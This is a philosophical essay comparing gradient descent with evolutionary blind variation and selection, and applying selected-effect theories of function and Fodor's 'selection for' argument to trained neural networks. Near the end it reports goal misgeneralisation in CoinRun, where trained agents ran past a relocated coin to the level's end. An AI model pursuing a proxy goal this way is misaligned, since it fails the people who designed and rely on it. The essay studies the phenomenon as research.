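In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention: people come up with ideas without knowing which will succeed, and keep the ones that do. Variation is blind in Campbell's sense if a variant's usefulness doesn't influence whether it arises. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggests that the dispute over Campbell's theory has lasted so long partly because neither side defined its terms. He describes an idea by how likely the person was to produce it, how useful it proved, and what the person already knew about its usefulness. For example, someone trying keys in a lock is varying blindly if the keys are all unfamiliar, but not if she picks one because she remembers that it fits.

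Genetic mutation is blind in this sense. In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) models it as a random change centred on zero, with the same spread in every direction whatever the shape of the fitness landscape. He contrasts this with CMA-ES, an engineering method that adapts its mutations to favour directions that succeeded before. Gradient descent is even further from blind variation, because the program calculates each change from the loss. Only the starting weights and the order of the data are usually random.

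People also call evolution blind because it has no foresight. Selection doesn't favour a mutation that is harmful now because it would be useful a thousand generations later. Gradient descent has no foresight either. The gradient describes the loss only near the current weights, and the algorithm doesn't compute where a series of steps will lead. Many versions add momentum, but this isn't foresight, because momentum is a running average of recent gradients.

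Evolution is also blind in that no mind directs it towards a goal. The same is true of the training program, although the people who chose the loss had a goal. Variation can be blind even when a mind directs selection. A dog breeder, for example, has a goal and some foresight, but the mutations in the litter are unrelated to either. So the important difference between evolution and gradient descent is how variation arises.

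Campbell might have denied that this contrast is fundamental. *The Principle of Blind Variation* agrees with him that all non-blind variation draws on earlier blind variation. For example, our expectations about what will solve a practical problem come from past trial and error. One could say the same of gradient descent, since mathematicians and engineers presumably made many false starts before they had backpropagation. But if D, the number that rises for dogs in the picture-sorting network, has a selected-effect function, that function has to come from what happened to D, and none of those false starts produced or rejected a version of D.

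### How selection can follow a gradient

Suppose a network has weights *w* and loss *L*. Make many copies, and add to each copy a small random change *d*, with independent, normally distributed components of mean zero and variance *s*². Then keep copies in proportion to exp(−*b* × loss), where *b* is the strength of selection. For small changes the loss is almost linear, so with *g* as the gradient,

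$$L(w + d) \approx L(w) + g \cdot d$$

How common a given change is among the survivors depends on how often mutation produces it and how often selection keeps it. Multiplying the two and completing the square gives

$$e^{-|d|^2/2s^2} \; e^{-b\, g \cdot d} \;\propto\; e^{-|d \,+\, b s^2 g|^2/2s^2}$$

The right-hand side is a normal distribution with the same spread as before but a new centre. The average surviving change is therefore

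$$\langle d \rangle_{\text{kept}} = -\,b s^2 g$$

This is a step of gradient descent with step size *bs*², although nobody calculated *g* and perhaps no single copy moved exactly along it. Selection removed more of the copies whose loss had gone up.

Individual changes can vary so much that they obscure the average. For Sanderson's two weights, with gradient components of 3.2 and 0.1, setting *s* to 0.001 and *b* to 100 gives average surviving changes of −0.00032 and −0.00001. Individual changes typically differ from these averages by about 0.001. Averaging about ten survivors would reduce the scatter to the size of the larger shift, while reducing it to the size of the smaller shift would require about 10,000.

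The same result follows from population genetics. The Price equation, published by George Price in 1970, describes how a population's average trait changes from one generation to the next. In Grimmer's version, if mutations average to zero, this change equals the population's variance multiplied by the slope of relative fitness against the trait. If fitness is exp(−*b* × loss) and the variance is small, the slope is close to −*b* times the gradient, so the change is again about −*bs*²*g*. Evolution is therefore related to gradient methods, and Russell Lande's equation for evolving traits, from the 1970s, already has the form of gradient ascent.

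A population isn't even necessary. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analyse a single network that undergoes one mutation after another. Each mutation adds independent Gaussian noise with variance *σ*² to every weight. The program always accepts a mutation that leaves the loss no higher, and accepts one that raises the loss by Δ*L* with probability exp(−*b*Δ*L*). Otherwise it goes back to the old network. In the limit of small mutations, the weights follow

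$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\frac{b\sigma^2}{2}\, g + \text{Gaussian noise}$$

The drift is half as large as in the earlier derivation because this rule accepts every improvement equally, however large, so only the rejection of harmful mutations pushes the network downhill. If the program never accepts an increase in loss, the average step still points down the gradient, but its length no longer depends on how steep the gradient is. Engineers sometimes limit step length in gradient descent in a similar way, to prevent very large steps.

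Whitelam and colleagues checked their result by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. For a network with 90 parameters, they compared gradient descent with the average of 1,000 separate mutation runs that never accepted an increase in loss. Individual runs fluctuated around the gradient-descent path, and their average stayed close to it, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. For a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 runs was almost identical to the network that gradient descent produced. When they allowed some increases in loss, single runs looked very little like gradient descent, though the average of 1,000 still roughly matched it.

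The correspondence is exact only as the size of the mutations approaches zero. With larger mutations, the network may still learn but no longer follows gradient descent, and with very large ones it doesn't learn in any practical amount of time. The experiments also used small networks learning a simple curve, so they confirm the derivation but don't show how useful mutation would be for training a language model.

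### How much the equivalence establishes

A simpler argument doesn't need the exponential rule. Suppose a parent splits into an exact copy and a slightly mutated one, and the fitter of the two is more likely to survive. If fitness is a fixed function of the weights and small mutations are equally likely in every direction, the average surviving mutation points along the gradient of fitness. This result alone doesn't show that natural selection is stochastic gradient descent, the version that estimates each gradient from a batch of examples.

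But the randomness in gradient descent differs from the randomness in blind variation. If two weights have gradients that average zero over all the training pictures but are equal to each other on any single picture, each batch will push both weights in the same direction by the same amount, whereas random mutations will move them independently. One can fix the model of evolution by adding a shared random environment, such as a series of hard winters that favours particular combinations of traits. This is reasonable, but it makes the equivalence between the two processes depend on which features of evolution the model includes.

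The proof's argument from symmetry worries me more than the noise does. When mutations favour no direction and the loss is nearly linear nearby, the gradient is the only direction the average step could follow. Under these conditions, almost any local search that tends to prefer a lower loss would also follow the gradient on average. The result therefore shows little about natural selection in particular, and I would be surprised if such a general result settled which processes create functions.

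Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, takes this generality much further. He derives a single form for changes in parameters:

$$\text{change} = \text{metric} \times \text{force} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

The force is usually the slope of performance, the metric rescales the step in each direction, and the bias covers extra influences such as momentum. In natural selection, the metric is the population's covariance matrix, which records how much each trait varies and how traits vary together. As the population concentrates around one point, the slopes that describe selection across it become ordinary gradients. Machine learning may involve no population, and the engineer chooses the metric or has the program calculate it.

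Frank's law covers natural selection, stochastic gradient descent, Bayesian updating and Newton's method, a technique for finding the maximum or minimum of a function. Frank describes the law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, and initially as just a way of dividing change into parts. This limits what it can contribute to a theory of content. Nobody thinks that each number in a calculation by Newton's method acquires a selected-effect function, so fitting the law can't be enough to give something such a function.

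Grimmer objects that Frank's law classifies algorithms without showing which evolutionary mechanisms could carry them out. He also complains that Whitelam and colleagues took their acceptance rule and their "evolutionary temperature" from statistical physics instead of population genetics. His own model is an asexual population in which an individual's fitness doesn't depend on what the others are like. He follows a small part of the population at a time, and shows that this part obeys a gradient rule plus random drift of a specific size:

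$$W_g = \mu^2 I - (V_{g+1} - V_g)$$

Here *W* is the covariance of the drift in generation *g*, *μ*² is the variance of mutations, *I* is the identity matrix (so mutations are equally large in all directions), and *V* is the covariance of the part of the population being followed. If that covariance stays constant, the drift is as large as the mutations. With this noise added, stochastic gradient descent becomes a faithful simulation of evolution in such a population. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, also needs a change to its momentum term. Ordinary training doesn't include this noise, so by Grimmer's own standard it isn't a simulation of evolution.

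Grimmer illustrates the practical difference with a maze in which fitness is constant along the corridors and falls sharply to zero at the walls, with a single exit to a region of higher fitness. A population in a remote corner gradually spreads through the corridors, because mutation keeps producing individuals a little further along, and eventually some of them reach the exit. Gradient descent started in the middle of a corridor would stay where it was, because the gradient there is zero. The two processes behave alike only where the population is compact enough for one slope to describe the fitness landscape across it.

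### The cost of guessing

Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, accepts that evolution approaches gradient descent under a handful of assumptions, and describes backpropagation as a vastly more efficient way to calculate the same update. Some geometry shows how large the advantage can be. In *n* dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the gradient averages zero, and its typical size is

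$$|\cos\theta| \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In a network with many weights, a random direction is usually almost perpendicular to the gradient. A random direction of length one spreads its squared length evenly, on average, over *n* perpendicular directions, where *n* is the number of weights, and the gradient lies along one of them. The cosine of the angle between the random direction and the gradient is therefore typically about 1/√*n*, which is about 0.009 for the 13,002 parameters of Sanderson's digit-reader and about 0.00003 for a billion weights. With a billion weights, a small random step typically changes the loss by about 1/30,000 as much as a step of the same length along the gradient, and half of all random steps make the loss worse.

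One can find the gradient by trial, for instance by changing one weight at a time and measuring the loss after each change. That takes 13,003 runs for the digit-reader, including one with no change, and a billion and one for the larger network. Backpropagation gets every component of the gradient from a single forward run and a backward calculation that takes only a few times as much computation. Mutation can still be worth using, and Whitelam and colleagues cite work in which evolutionary methods compete with gradient-based ones on hard problems where a network learns by acting. But because blind search needs so many more runs, it might never reach, in a realistic time, a state that gradient descent finds easily.

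Formal learning theory identifies another kind of limit on blind search. Valiant's *Evolvability* treats evolution as learning guided only by overall performance across many examples, not by individual examples. If resources can grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and every combination of inputs is equally likely, evolution can reach any monotone conjunction but not parity functions. A monotone conjunction, such as "has fur and has a snout", is true when all the features on a list are present, while a parity function is true when an odd number of them are.

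Parity is hard for selection because a candidate rule that leaves just one feature off the correct list is right exactly half the time, the same as guessing. Selection therefore has no basis for favoring one candidate over another until one has the whole list right. The problem is easy with access to the individual examples, since each gives an equation and ordinary algebra can solve the equations together.

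The limits also depend on how the scoring works. If inputs can follow any distribution and the score only counts right and wrong answers, even conjunctions can't evolve. If the score reflects how far off each answer was, simple mutations can evolve any rule that compares a weighted sum with a threshold, provided the examples aren't too close to the threshold. Gradient descent also relies on this kind of graded feedback. Parity doesn't separate the two processes neatly either, because the gradient for a long parity function, averaged over all inputs, barely depends on which features the function includes. In Valiant's model, evolution has access to only limited information, and gradient descent on small batches of labelled examples is under a looser restriction.

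### What a gradient is evidence of

Consider the weight on the connection from a snout-detecting neuron to D. Backpropagation calculates its gradient component as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = a_{\text{snout}} \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_D}$$

where *a* is the snout neuron's activation on this picture and *z* is the total input to D. If the activation is 0.8 and the second factor is −0.5, the component is −0.4. Raising the weight by 0.01 would therefore lower the loss on this picture by about 0.004. The program gets this figure without ever running a network that has the higher weight.

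A gradient component is thus evidence of how the loss would have differed if one weight had been slightly different and everything else the same. In natural selection, the corresponding information comes only from organisms that actually live and die. Frank draws a related contrast. In a biological population, we can compare the frequencies before and after selection, but the forces that connect them are hidden, whereas a learning algorithm computes the next weights from the current weights and a known rule.

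Each component of the gradient gives how the loss would change if one weight changed slightly and the others stayed fixed, but gradient descent changes all the weights at once. A step that is too large can therefore raise the loss. The mutation procedure that Whitelam and colleagues studied compares the new network with the old one and may restore the old one, whereas plain gradient descent keeps the new weights even if the loss rises. A bad step lasts until later gradients reverse it. Gradient descent therefore differs from Campbell's scheme in how it retains changes as well as in how it generates them.

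A gradient also measures how the network's error would change if its weights were slightly different, not if the world were different. If every dog in the training pictures has both a snout and fur, the gradient doesn't directly measure how well the network would do on a dog with only one of them. The gradient alone therefore doesn't answer Jerry Fodor's argument that selection cannot distinguish between properties that always occur together. The training program, not D, calculates the gradient, so the use of counterfactuals in training is no reason to think that the network's own states have counterfactual content.

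The two processes differ in other ways even where their average steps agree. Ordinary training has no population, since the program keeps one current set of weights and overwrites it at each step. It also has no reproduction, since copies of the finished weights play no part in the training.

Gradient descent also assigns credit differently. An organism survives or dies as a whole, so a useless gene can spread because it lies close to a useful one on the same chromosome. Backpropagation calculates a separate gradient component for each weight, so a batch's gradient doesn't change a connection that made no difference to the loss on that batch, however well the network did. This makes it easier to explain why training strengthened one connection and not its neighbour. Training can still strengthen a connection because of a coincidence in the data, such as lawns appearing behind dogs in the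 images.

Finally, the training signal can include the right answer. The digit-reader's target scores specify which output should go up and which nine should go down, whereas a toad's hunger after a wasted snap doesn't specify what it should have snapped at.

### Reinforcement learning as a mixed case

Some of the tuning that turns a text predictor into a chatbot uses reinforcement learning, in which the network tries something and then receives a reward. Buckman says this requires a great deal of trial and error. Reinforcement learning combines a kind of variation and selection with gradient descent, at different levels.

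Suppose a language model has to solve an arithmetic problem, and a program checks its final answer. The training program samples from the model's next-token probabilities until it has a whole answer. It might collect eight answers in this way, of which two are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the average is 0.25, so correct answers score 0.75 above average and incorrect ones 0.25 below. In a simple version of the method, each answer contributes a change to the weights of

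$$\Delta w = \eta \,(r - \bar{r})\, \frac{\partial \log p(\text{answer})}{\partial w}$$

where *r* is its reward, *r̄* is the average reward, and *p* is the probability that the model gave to that answer. The update makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less so.

The sampled answers are real variants, and the program has to produce them before it can reward them. The gradient in the formula shows how each weight affects the probability of an answer, but not how to improve the answer, because the checker is a separate program and backpropagation doesn't run through it. If all eight answers are wrong, they all have the average reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem. In supervised training, the model could have learned from the correct answer without ever producing it.

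The variation is only partly blind in Campbell's sense. Chance determines which of the eight answers the program draws, but the probabilities come from earlier training and already favour approaches that have worked. This fits Campbell's idea that past trial and error guides later trials. Credit is also coarser than in supervised learning, because one reward applies to the whole answer. Training therefore reinforces a pointless detour in a correct solution along with the steps that mattered, much as a useless gene can spread with a useful one. Only comparison over many samples separates the detour from the useful steps.

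Still, the variation and competition here are among answers. The program calculates how to change D, as in ordinary gradient descent, from how D affected the probabilities of the answers that did well or badly, rather than sampling eight versions of D and keeping the best.

### Can there be functions without a population?

On the traditional version of the theory, selected-effect functions require reproduction. Training doesn't copy D into a new generation, so on this version D doesn't get a selected-effect function from training.

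*A generalized selected effects theory of function* (Garson, 2016) drops this requirement. On Garson's theory, a trait's function is the activity that contributed to its bearer's differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. A connection between neurons might then acquire a function because it persisted while others disappeared, even though it left no offspring. *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* (Roloff) reports that Garson cites such products of neural selection and behaviours learned through reward as new traits that Ruth Millikan's theory cannot capture.

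Millikan's theory can handle novelty through what she calls derived proper functions. A chameleon's colour-changing mechanism has the function of matching the skin to whatever is behind it. When the animal sits on a surface no chameleon has ever encountered, its new pattern has the function of matching that surface, because the mechanism's function is to produce such a match. One could say that D similarly derives its function from the training procedure. But people made the training procedure for their own purposes, so this explanation makes it harder to answer a sceptic who thinks D's content also derives from those purposes.

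Garson's theory avoids that difficulty if training involves differential retention within a population. *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) defines a population as a collection of individuals that affect each other's chances of persisting or reproducing. Without some such restriction, the theory would assign functions to far too many things. Hard pebbles on a beach last longer than soft ones because they are hard, but lasting isn't the function of their hardness. The restriction is controversial, and its boundary is difficult to draw, since pebbles that grind against one another may affect each other's chances of persisting. Bourrat (2021) describes selection between reproducing organisms as the case that selected-effect theories fit most naturally, and treats Garson's proposal as an extension beyond it.

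Ordinary training has no population of networks, but there may be a population inside the network. With the squared-error loss, the push on each weight is proportional to how far the output is from its target. Once D has brought the "dog" score close to the right value, little error remains, so D's success leaves only a weak push for a second neuron that was starting to respond to dogs. Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step (weight decay), so a connection lasts only if the gradient keeps restoring it. This looks a good deal like competition for retention.

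The comparison is weaker at the start of training. The neurons in a random network respond to nothing recognisable, and training gradually reshapes them all, so there is no set of finished dog-detectors from which gradient descent keeps the best. On a strict reading of Garson's definition, one could say that training constructs D and doesn't retain it, and that the rival that never developed isn't an individual that lost a competition. Merely possible networks can't persist or fail to persist, so those near the current network can't be counted as the population, even though the gradient compares the current weights with slightly different ones.

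The alternative is to drop the requirement of a population and require only that a state be there because of its effects. Gradient descent seems to fit that condition well. The connection from the snout neuron to D grew because D's effect on the output lowered the loss. If that effect had raised the loss, the program would have weakened the connection. A trait can spread through a small biological population by luck alone, whereas each step of training depends on a calculated effect, and luck affects only the starting weights and the choice of data.

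A selected-effect function has to come from what a trait has already done. By the end of training, D has a long record of effects that explain why the program strengthened it. D forms over thousands of steps, and at each one the program calculates the change from D's activation on actual pictures and that activation's influence on the output. One might object that the program makes each change before the new weight has had any effect. This is true of any single step, but it overlooks the effects D has had over the whole of training.

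A marble in a bowl poses a harder problem for the view that a state has a function if a corrective process maintains it. The marble moves downhill in height much as a network moves downhill in loss, and it rolls back if you nudge it away from the bottom. Its position persists because departures from it get corrected, yet the position has no function.

I think the condition can exclude the marble without bringing back the population, but it has to require more than being "kept because of its effects". The marble's position doesn't cause its low height, because being at the bottom is the same thing as being low. D does have effects, since it takes different values for different pictures, later layers respond to those values, and the results determine whether training strengthens or weakens the connections that produce them. Shea's requirement that a system produce an outcome reliably in varied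 circumstances would exclude the marble for a similar reason. This distinction is principled, but some cases remain borderline, such as physical devices that adjust their own parts in response to inputs.

It also avoids an odd result. Suppose one program trains a network by testing tiny random mutations and rejecting the failures, while another trains an identical network by gradient descent. By the argument of Whitelam and colleagues, the weights could follow very nearly the same path on average. If functions required real variants that lost, D could have a function in the first network and none in the second, even though the same effects of D explained its presence in both. Historical theorists could accept this, since they already accept that duplicates can differ in content. But with Swamp LLM they could point out that one duplicate's past contained no learning. Here both pasts contain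 feedback on what D did, and it is hard to see why D's function should depend on whether there were discarded copies.

If functions require competing variants, reinforcement learning provides them. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so making one answer more likely makes others less likely, and the answers affect each other's chances as Garson's definition requires. On that view, the first clear functions in a chatbot would belong to its ways of answering and would date from tuning. States like D, which pre-training had already formed by calculation, would have functions only if contributing to a successful answer were enough to give them one.

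## Which of two correlated features a trained network represents

Suppose training gives D, the picture-sorter's number for dogs, the function of responding to something. The training photographs may still not determine what that something is. If every dog in them stands on grass and nothing else does, a state that responds to grass lowers the loss as much as a state that responds to dogs. Jerry Fodor thought this difficulty ruined any attempt to derive content from selection, and he later thought it also ruined the theory of natural selection.

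### Fodor's argument

Fodor's *Against Darwinism* starts with a frog that snaps at flies. If every fly around its pond is a small black dot, and vice versa, a frog that catches one also catches the other and eats equally well. Any process that keeps fly-catchers therefore keeps dot-catchers. But "there was selection for catching flies" and "there was selection for catching black dots" seem to be different claims, and only the first would give the frog's state the content *fly*. Philosophers call a phrase intensional (with an *s*) if swapping two terms that apply to exactly the same things can make a true statement false. "Selection for" is intensional, like "belief that", but plain "selection" is not.

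Fodor holds that the two claims differ in what they imply about situations that never arose. If frogs were selected for catching flies, then frogs that snap at any black dot would have done badly in a pond where most of the dots were airgun pellets. No such pond existed, so something else has to make the claim about it true, and Fodor can think of only two candidates.

Fodor considers whether a mind or a law could settle which of two correlated traits is selected for. In his example, Granny breeds zinnias to sell at market, and the ones that fetch the best price happen to have elaborate roots. She is selecting for price because that is what she has in mind, so she would breed zinnias with short roots if those fetched the best price. Natural selection has no mind to settle the question in this way. A law could settle it, since laws cover cases that never occur. But whether a trait helps an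 animal depends on almost everything else about the animal and its surroundings. Being green is useful against a green background, for example, unless it also hides the animal from its mates. Fodor therefore doubts that there are any laws about which traits succeed.

In a note, he adds that what selection favours is a lot like what a reward reinforces, and that we can't identify either from effects alone. Harnad's *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution* (2009), a response to Fodor's Montreal lectures, summarises the argument with an example. A trainer rewards an animal for choosing a green triangle over other things. The animal might be choosing things that are both green and triangular, anything green, or anything triangular, and the rewards are consistent with all three.

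Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini expanded the argument into a book, *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). They accept that there is a fact about which of two linked traits helps an animal to reproduce. Many reviewers thought they denied this, but in their replies they call the denial preposterous, since a scientist can suppress one trait, keep the other and see what happens. They argue that natural selection can't do this: "It can't look inside, and it can't run experiments". It is sensitive only to how strongly each trait correlates with success, and for perfectly linked traits the correlations are the same. Gradient descent has no mind either, so the argument seems to apply to it whenever two features always occur together in the training data.

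### Sieves and mechanisms

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober thinks the argument overlooks causes. In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010), he says there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms there to reproduce more successfully. Every heart both pumped blood and thumped, but only the pumping had this effect. If two genes always occur together in the wild, biologists can knock out one, then the other, then both, to see which affects reproduction. The experimenters have minds, but the causal difference they discover existed before the experiment.

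Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reply that this definition makes the theory empty, because if "selected for" just means "causes success", being selected for can't explain a trait's success. But biologists use the theory to explain why a trait is common now, and the trait's effects on earlier organisms can explain that.

*From Toys to Games* (Luque 2016) describes Sober's best-known illustration, a toy with four platforms, one above another, whose holes get narrower towards the bottom. When someone puts balls of various sizes on the top platform and shakes the toy, only the smallest reach the bottom, and these happen to be the green ones. There was selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because a small red ball would also have fallen through and a large green one would not.

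Fodor discusses a version of this example and accepts that such a device sorts for size or shape, not colour. He says the structure of the mechanism makes the counterfactuals true, without a mind or a law of selection. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, points out that this is a large concession, because if a mechanism can do this in a toy, mechanisms in nature can do it too, without minds or laws. Fodor's remaining objection is that these mechanisms are too varied for there to be a general theory of selection. Even if that objection works against biology, it does little to undermine a claim about one trained network. Such a claim needs only one mechanism, the training procedure, and programmers wrote every step of it.

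Unlike training, the toy works by blocking things. Luque argues that blocking is not essential to selection, and replaces the toy with a computer game in which red and blue balls of equal size fill a screen. Each generation, every blue ball adds two copies of itself and every red ball adds one. No ball disappears, but after seven generations there are 547 blue balls and 53 red ones. There has been selection for colour and not for size, so Sober's distinction does not require a filter. The game still depends on copying, which ordinary training doesn't involve.

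### What a further experiment finds

Harnad replies that the puzzle about the green triangle can be solved by running more experiments, such as offering the animal a green square and a red triangle and seeing which it picks. Biologists can find out in the same way whether a fox owes its success to its speed or to its smooth tail. Harnad regards this as normal science and not a problem for Darwin's theory.

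He is right that there is something to discover, but the experiment directly reveals only a disposition. Suppose the animal picks the green square. The state that guided it was correct if it means *green*, but misrepresented the square if it means *triangle*. The choice is compatible with both hypotheses, because an animal's dispositions include dispositions to make mistakes.

The heart experiment also differs from Harnad's in that the biologist changes a trait and checks whether the organism still succeeds, while Harnad's experimenter changes the stimulus and checks whether the animal still responds. The equivalent of the heart result would be finding out which feature the trainer rewarded. If the trainer would have rewarded a red triangle but not a green square, then being triangular was what earned the food, even if the animal had learned to look only for green. Anyone proposing a theory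 of content has to explain whether the rewarded feature or the one the animal learned to look for matters when the two differ.

Testing an animal can also change what it has learned. If it gets no food for choosing the green square, it may learn that green alone is not enough. A researcher can avoid this in a network by keeping the weights fixed during the test.

### The green triangle in two weights

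A network with two inputs and one output is enough to show what gradient descent does with Fodor's problem. Let *g* be 1 for green things and 0 for others, and let *t* be 1 for triangles and 0 for others. The output and the loss are

$$y = w_g\,g + w_t\,t, \qquad L = (\text{target} - y)^2$$

The only training example is a green triangle, with inputs (1, 1) and target 1. Both weights start at zero. The gradient components are

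$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_g} = -2(1-y)\,g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = -2(1-y)\,t$$

Because *g* and *t* are equal, the two weights always change by the same amount. With a step size of 0.1, each weight goes from 0 to 0.2, then 0.32, then 0.392, and approaches 0.5. The output is 1 when both weights are 0.5.

After training, a green square and a red triangle each produce an output of 0.5. Whether the network "chooses" them depends on the cut-off. At 0.75 it chooses only things that are both green and triangular, and at 0.25 it chooses anything that is green or triangular. The cut-off played no part in training, so the training history gives no reason to prefer one of these descriptions over the other.

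Now suppose the input codes green as 2 instead of 1, so colour is a stronger signal than shape. The inputs for the green triangle are then (2, 1), so green's weight grows twice as fast as the triangle's, and the weights end at (0.4, 0.2). Green now supplies 0.8 of the output and the triangle 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, the network accepts green squares and rejects red triangles, although the target hasn't changed.

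An extra layer can make this preference almost complete. Suppose each feature reaches the output through two weights in a row, and all four weights start at 0.01. The gradient for each weight has the other weight on its path as a factor, so each path grows in proportion to its current strength, and green's path grows at twice the proportional rate of the other feature's. If the steps are small, green supplies about 99.3% of the output by the end of training.

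Adding a second example, a green square with target 0, removes the ambiguity. To fit both examples, the network needs a weight of 0 on green and 1 on triangle, and gradient descent with small enough steps reaches (0, 1) from any starting point in the two-weight network. At first, the error on the green triangle raises both weights. The output for the green square then rises above zero, and the resulting error lowers the green weight without affecting the triangle weight. Coding green as 2 does not change the final weights.

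Mutation and selection behave differently when the green triangle is the only example. With the original coding, every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits it exactly, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2). A mutation along this line doesn't change the loss, so selection can't oppose it. If the procedure tolerates tiny increases in loss, a network will keep drifting. With a typical movement of 0.01 along the line, 10,000 surviving mutations would carry it a distance of about 1, which is more than the 0.71 or so between (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0). The average of many networks would stay near (0.5, 0.5), consistent with the equivalence that Whitelam and colleagues proved, but many individual networks would be far from that average.

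The result of gradient descent also depends partly on chance. The green triangle changes both weights equally, so the difference between them stays the same. A network that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), with a larger weight on green only because that weight started larger. Weight decay would gradually remove the difference, but only because it penalises large weights, whatever they respond to.

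### What the gradient leaves out

Gradient descent thus gives each network a definite division between green and triangle, but this doesn't answer Fodor. The division came from how the inputs were coded and from the starting weights, while Fodor's counterfactuals concern different data rather than different weights. A trainer who cared only about triangles and one who cared only about green would have produced identical networks from the one green triangle.

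In this network, raising green's weight by 10 per cent has the same effect on the output as making the object 10 per cent greener. The gradient therefore contains some information about other inputs, namely how the loss would change if the object were slightly greener and the target stayed at 1. But it doesn't contain information about whether the target would stay the same. Only an actual example, or the rule that assigns the targets, can settle whether a green square should score 1 or 0.

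This also shows where Fodor's argument fails for trained networks. He asked what could make the counterfactuals true, and here the training mechanism does. The update rule determines which weights any set of examples would produce from a given starting point. If a program assigns the rewards, its rule also determines what would have been rewarded. If that program checks only for three sides, then being triangular caused the reward, even though every triangle in training was green. Fodor might object that this still depends on a mind, because a person wrote the program. But the program would keep rewarding triangles even if everyone forgot why it existed, just as the toy would keep sorting by size.

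His argument is stronger when the target was not based on a rule. If someone typed "1" beside a single picture without considering which of its features mattered, there may be no fact about whether the reward was for green or for triangles. Large collections of labelled photographs probably fall in between, since the labellers would not call most pictures of empty grass pictures of dogs, but have no settled view about toy dogs or wolves.

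### Training on features that always agree

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) gave full-sized networks a version of the green-triangle problem. They started with about 2.9 million artificial images of simple shapes that varied in colour, shape, size, orientation and position. For training, they selected images in which the features under study always varied together. For example, one colour might appear only with one shape and one size, so any one of these features would predict the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on images in which the features varied independently.

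They scored each network separately for each feature, by how often its answers matched the labels that feature alone would give. With three classes, a network that used only colour would score 100% for colour and 33.3% for shape, because each colour appears equally often with each of the three shapes in the test images. No network can score 100% for two features, because the features give different labels for some images.

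A plain feedforward network and a vision transformer scored close to 100% for colour and about 33% for every other feature. The third network, the 20-layer ResNet20, also relied most on colour but made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. Scimeca and colleagues trained each kind of network ten times from different random weights, and the ranking hardly changed. When they left colour out of the set of predictive features, the networks relied most on size.

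The preference therefore can't come mainly from the random starting weights, or from the labels, which fitted every feature equally well. Scimeca and colleagues argue that networks tend to learn features with low Kolmogorov complexity, which are roughly those that a short description can specify. Far more settings of the weights produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to find a simple one. The networks' preferences correlated well with estimates of each feature's complexity. When the researchers trained the networks on images where only a neglected feature predicted the label, the networks learned to use it.

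A second experiment used photographs of faces, with two classes each for ethnicity, gender and age. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. But none of these features was enough to explain the networks' perfect accuracy on pictures where all three agreed, and Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the networks were also using an unlabelled feature. This is a serious problem for Harnad's method, because an experiment can separate only the features that someone thought to vary.

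Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen had reported a similar preference in 2020. When two features predicted the label equally well, their networks came to represent mainly the one that was easier to read from the network before training. This resembles the advantage that green gets from being coded as 2. An easy feature sometimes suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better, so the problem can arise even when the features aren't perfectly correlated.

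Networks that learn to act can show the same ambiguity in what they pursue. In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps past obstacles and gets a reward for reaching a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agents still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

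Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent's skills carry over to the new situation, but it pursues something other than what its designers intended. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the agents much more likely to collect it. These levels broke the correlation, as the green square did in the two-weight network. The original test shows that the coin wasn't the main thing guiding the agents. It doesn't show whether they were heading for the end wall or simply heading right, since the two coincided both in training and in the test.

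### The frog's fly and the agent's coin

These experiments can show which feature a network uses, but they don't remove content indeterminacy, the problem that a state's history fits several contents equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that Sober's causal notion of selection rules out mere accompaniments, such as the heart's thumping, but explains that it doesn't settle what the frog's state represents. The frog got its food by detecting something small, dark and moving, so detecting that thing and swallowing something nutritious both helped it to survive, and Sober's notion rules out neither.

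*Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman, 2024) describes the steps by which a frog catches an insect. A speck crosses the frog's field of vision and projects an image on its retina. The frog's nervous system goes into a state, X, which makes the frog turn its head and shoot out its tongue. The tongue hits the speck and the frog swallows it. The speck is an insect, so it feeds the frog. An explanation of the frog's success includes all these steps, so X might mean that there is a speck, that there is an insect, or even that there is a certain image on the retina.

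In CoinRun, the agent reaches the far end by responding to something about the level's layout, and touching the coin there produces the reward. On Karen Neander's theory, the frog's state, like the toad's, means *small, dark, moving thing*, because the frog's visual system isn't sensitive to nutritional value, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that the system never had. By the same reasoning, if the state that guides the agent isn't sensitive to the coin, it represents the end of the level or the direction right, and it misrepresents nothing when the agent runs past the coin. However, extending a theory of sensory states to an agent's goals is a further step.

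On Ruth Millikan's approach, the agent's state would represent where the coin is, since running to the end was rewarded only because the coin was there. The state would then misrepresent the coin's position once the researchers had moved it. Both theories are compatible with every result in the CoinRun experiment. They differ on whether the agent, when it failed, misrepresented the coin's position or accurately represented something that no longer led to a reward.

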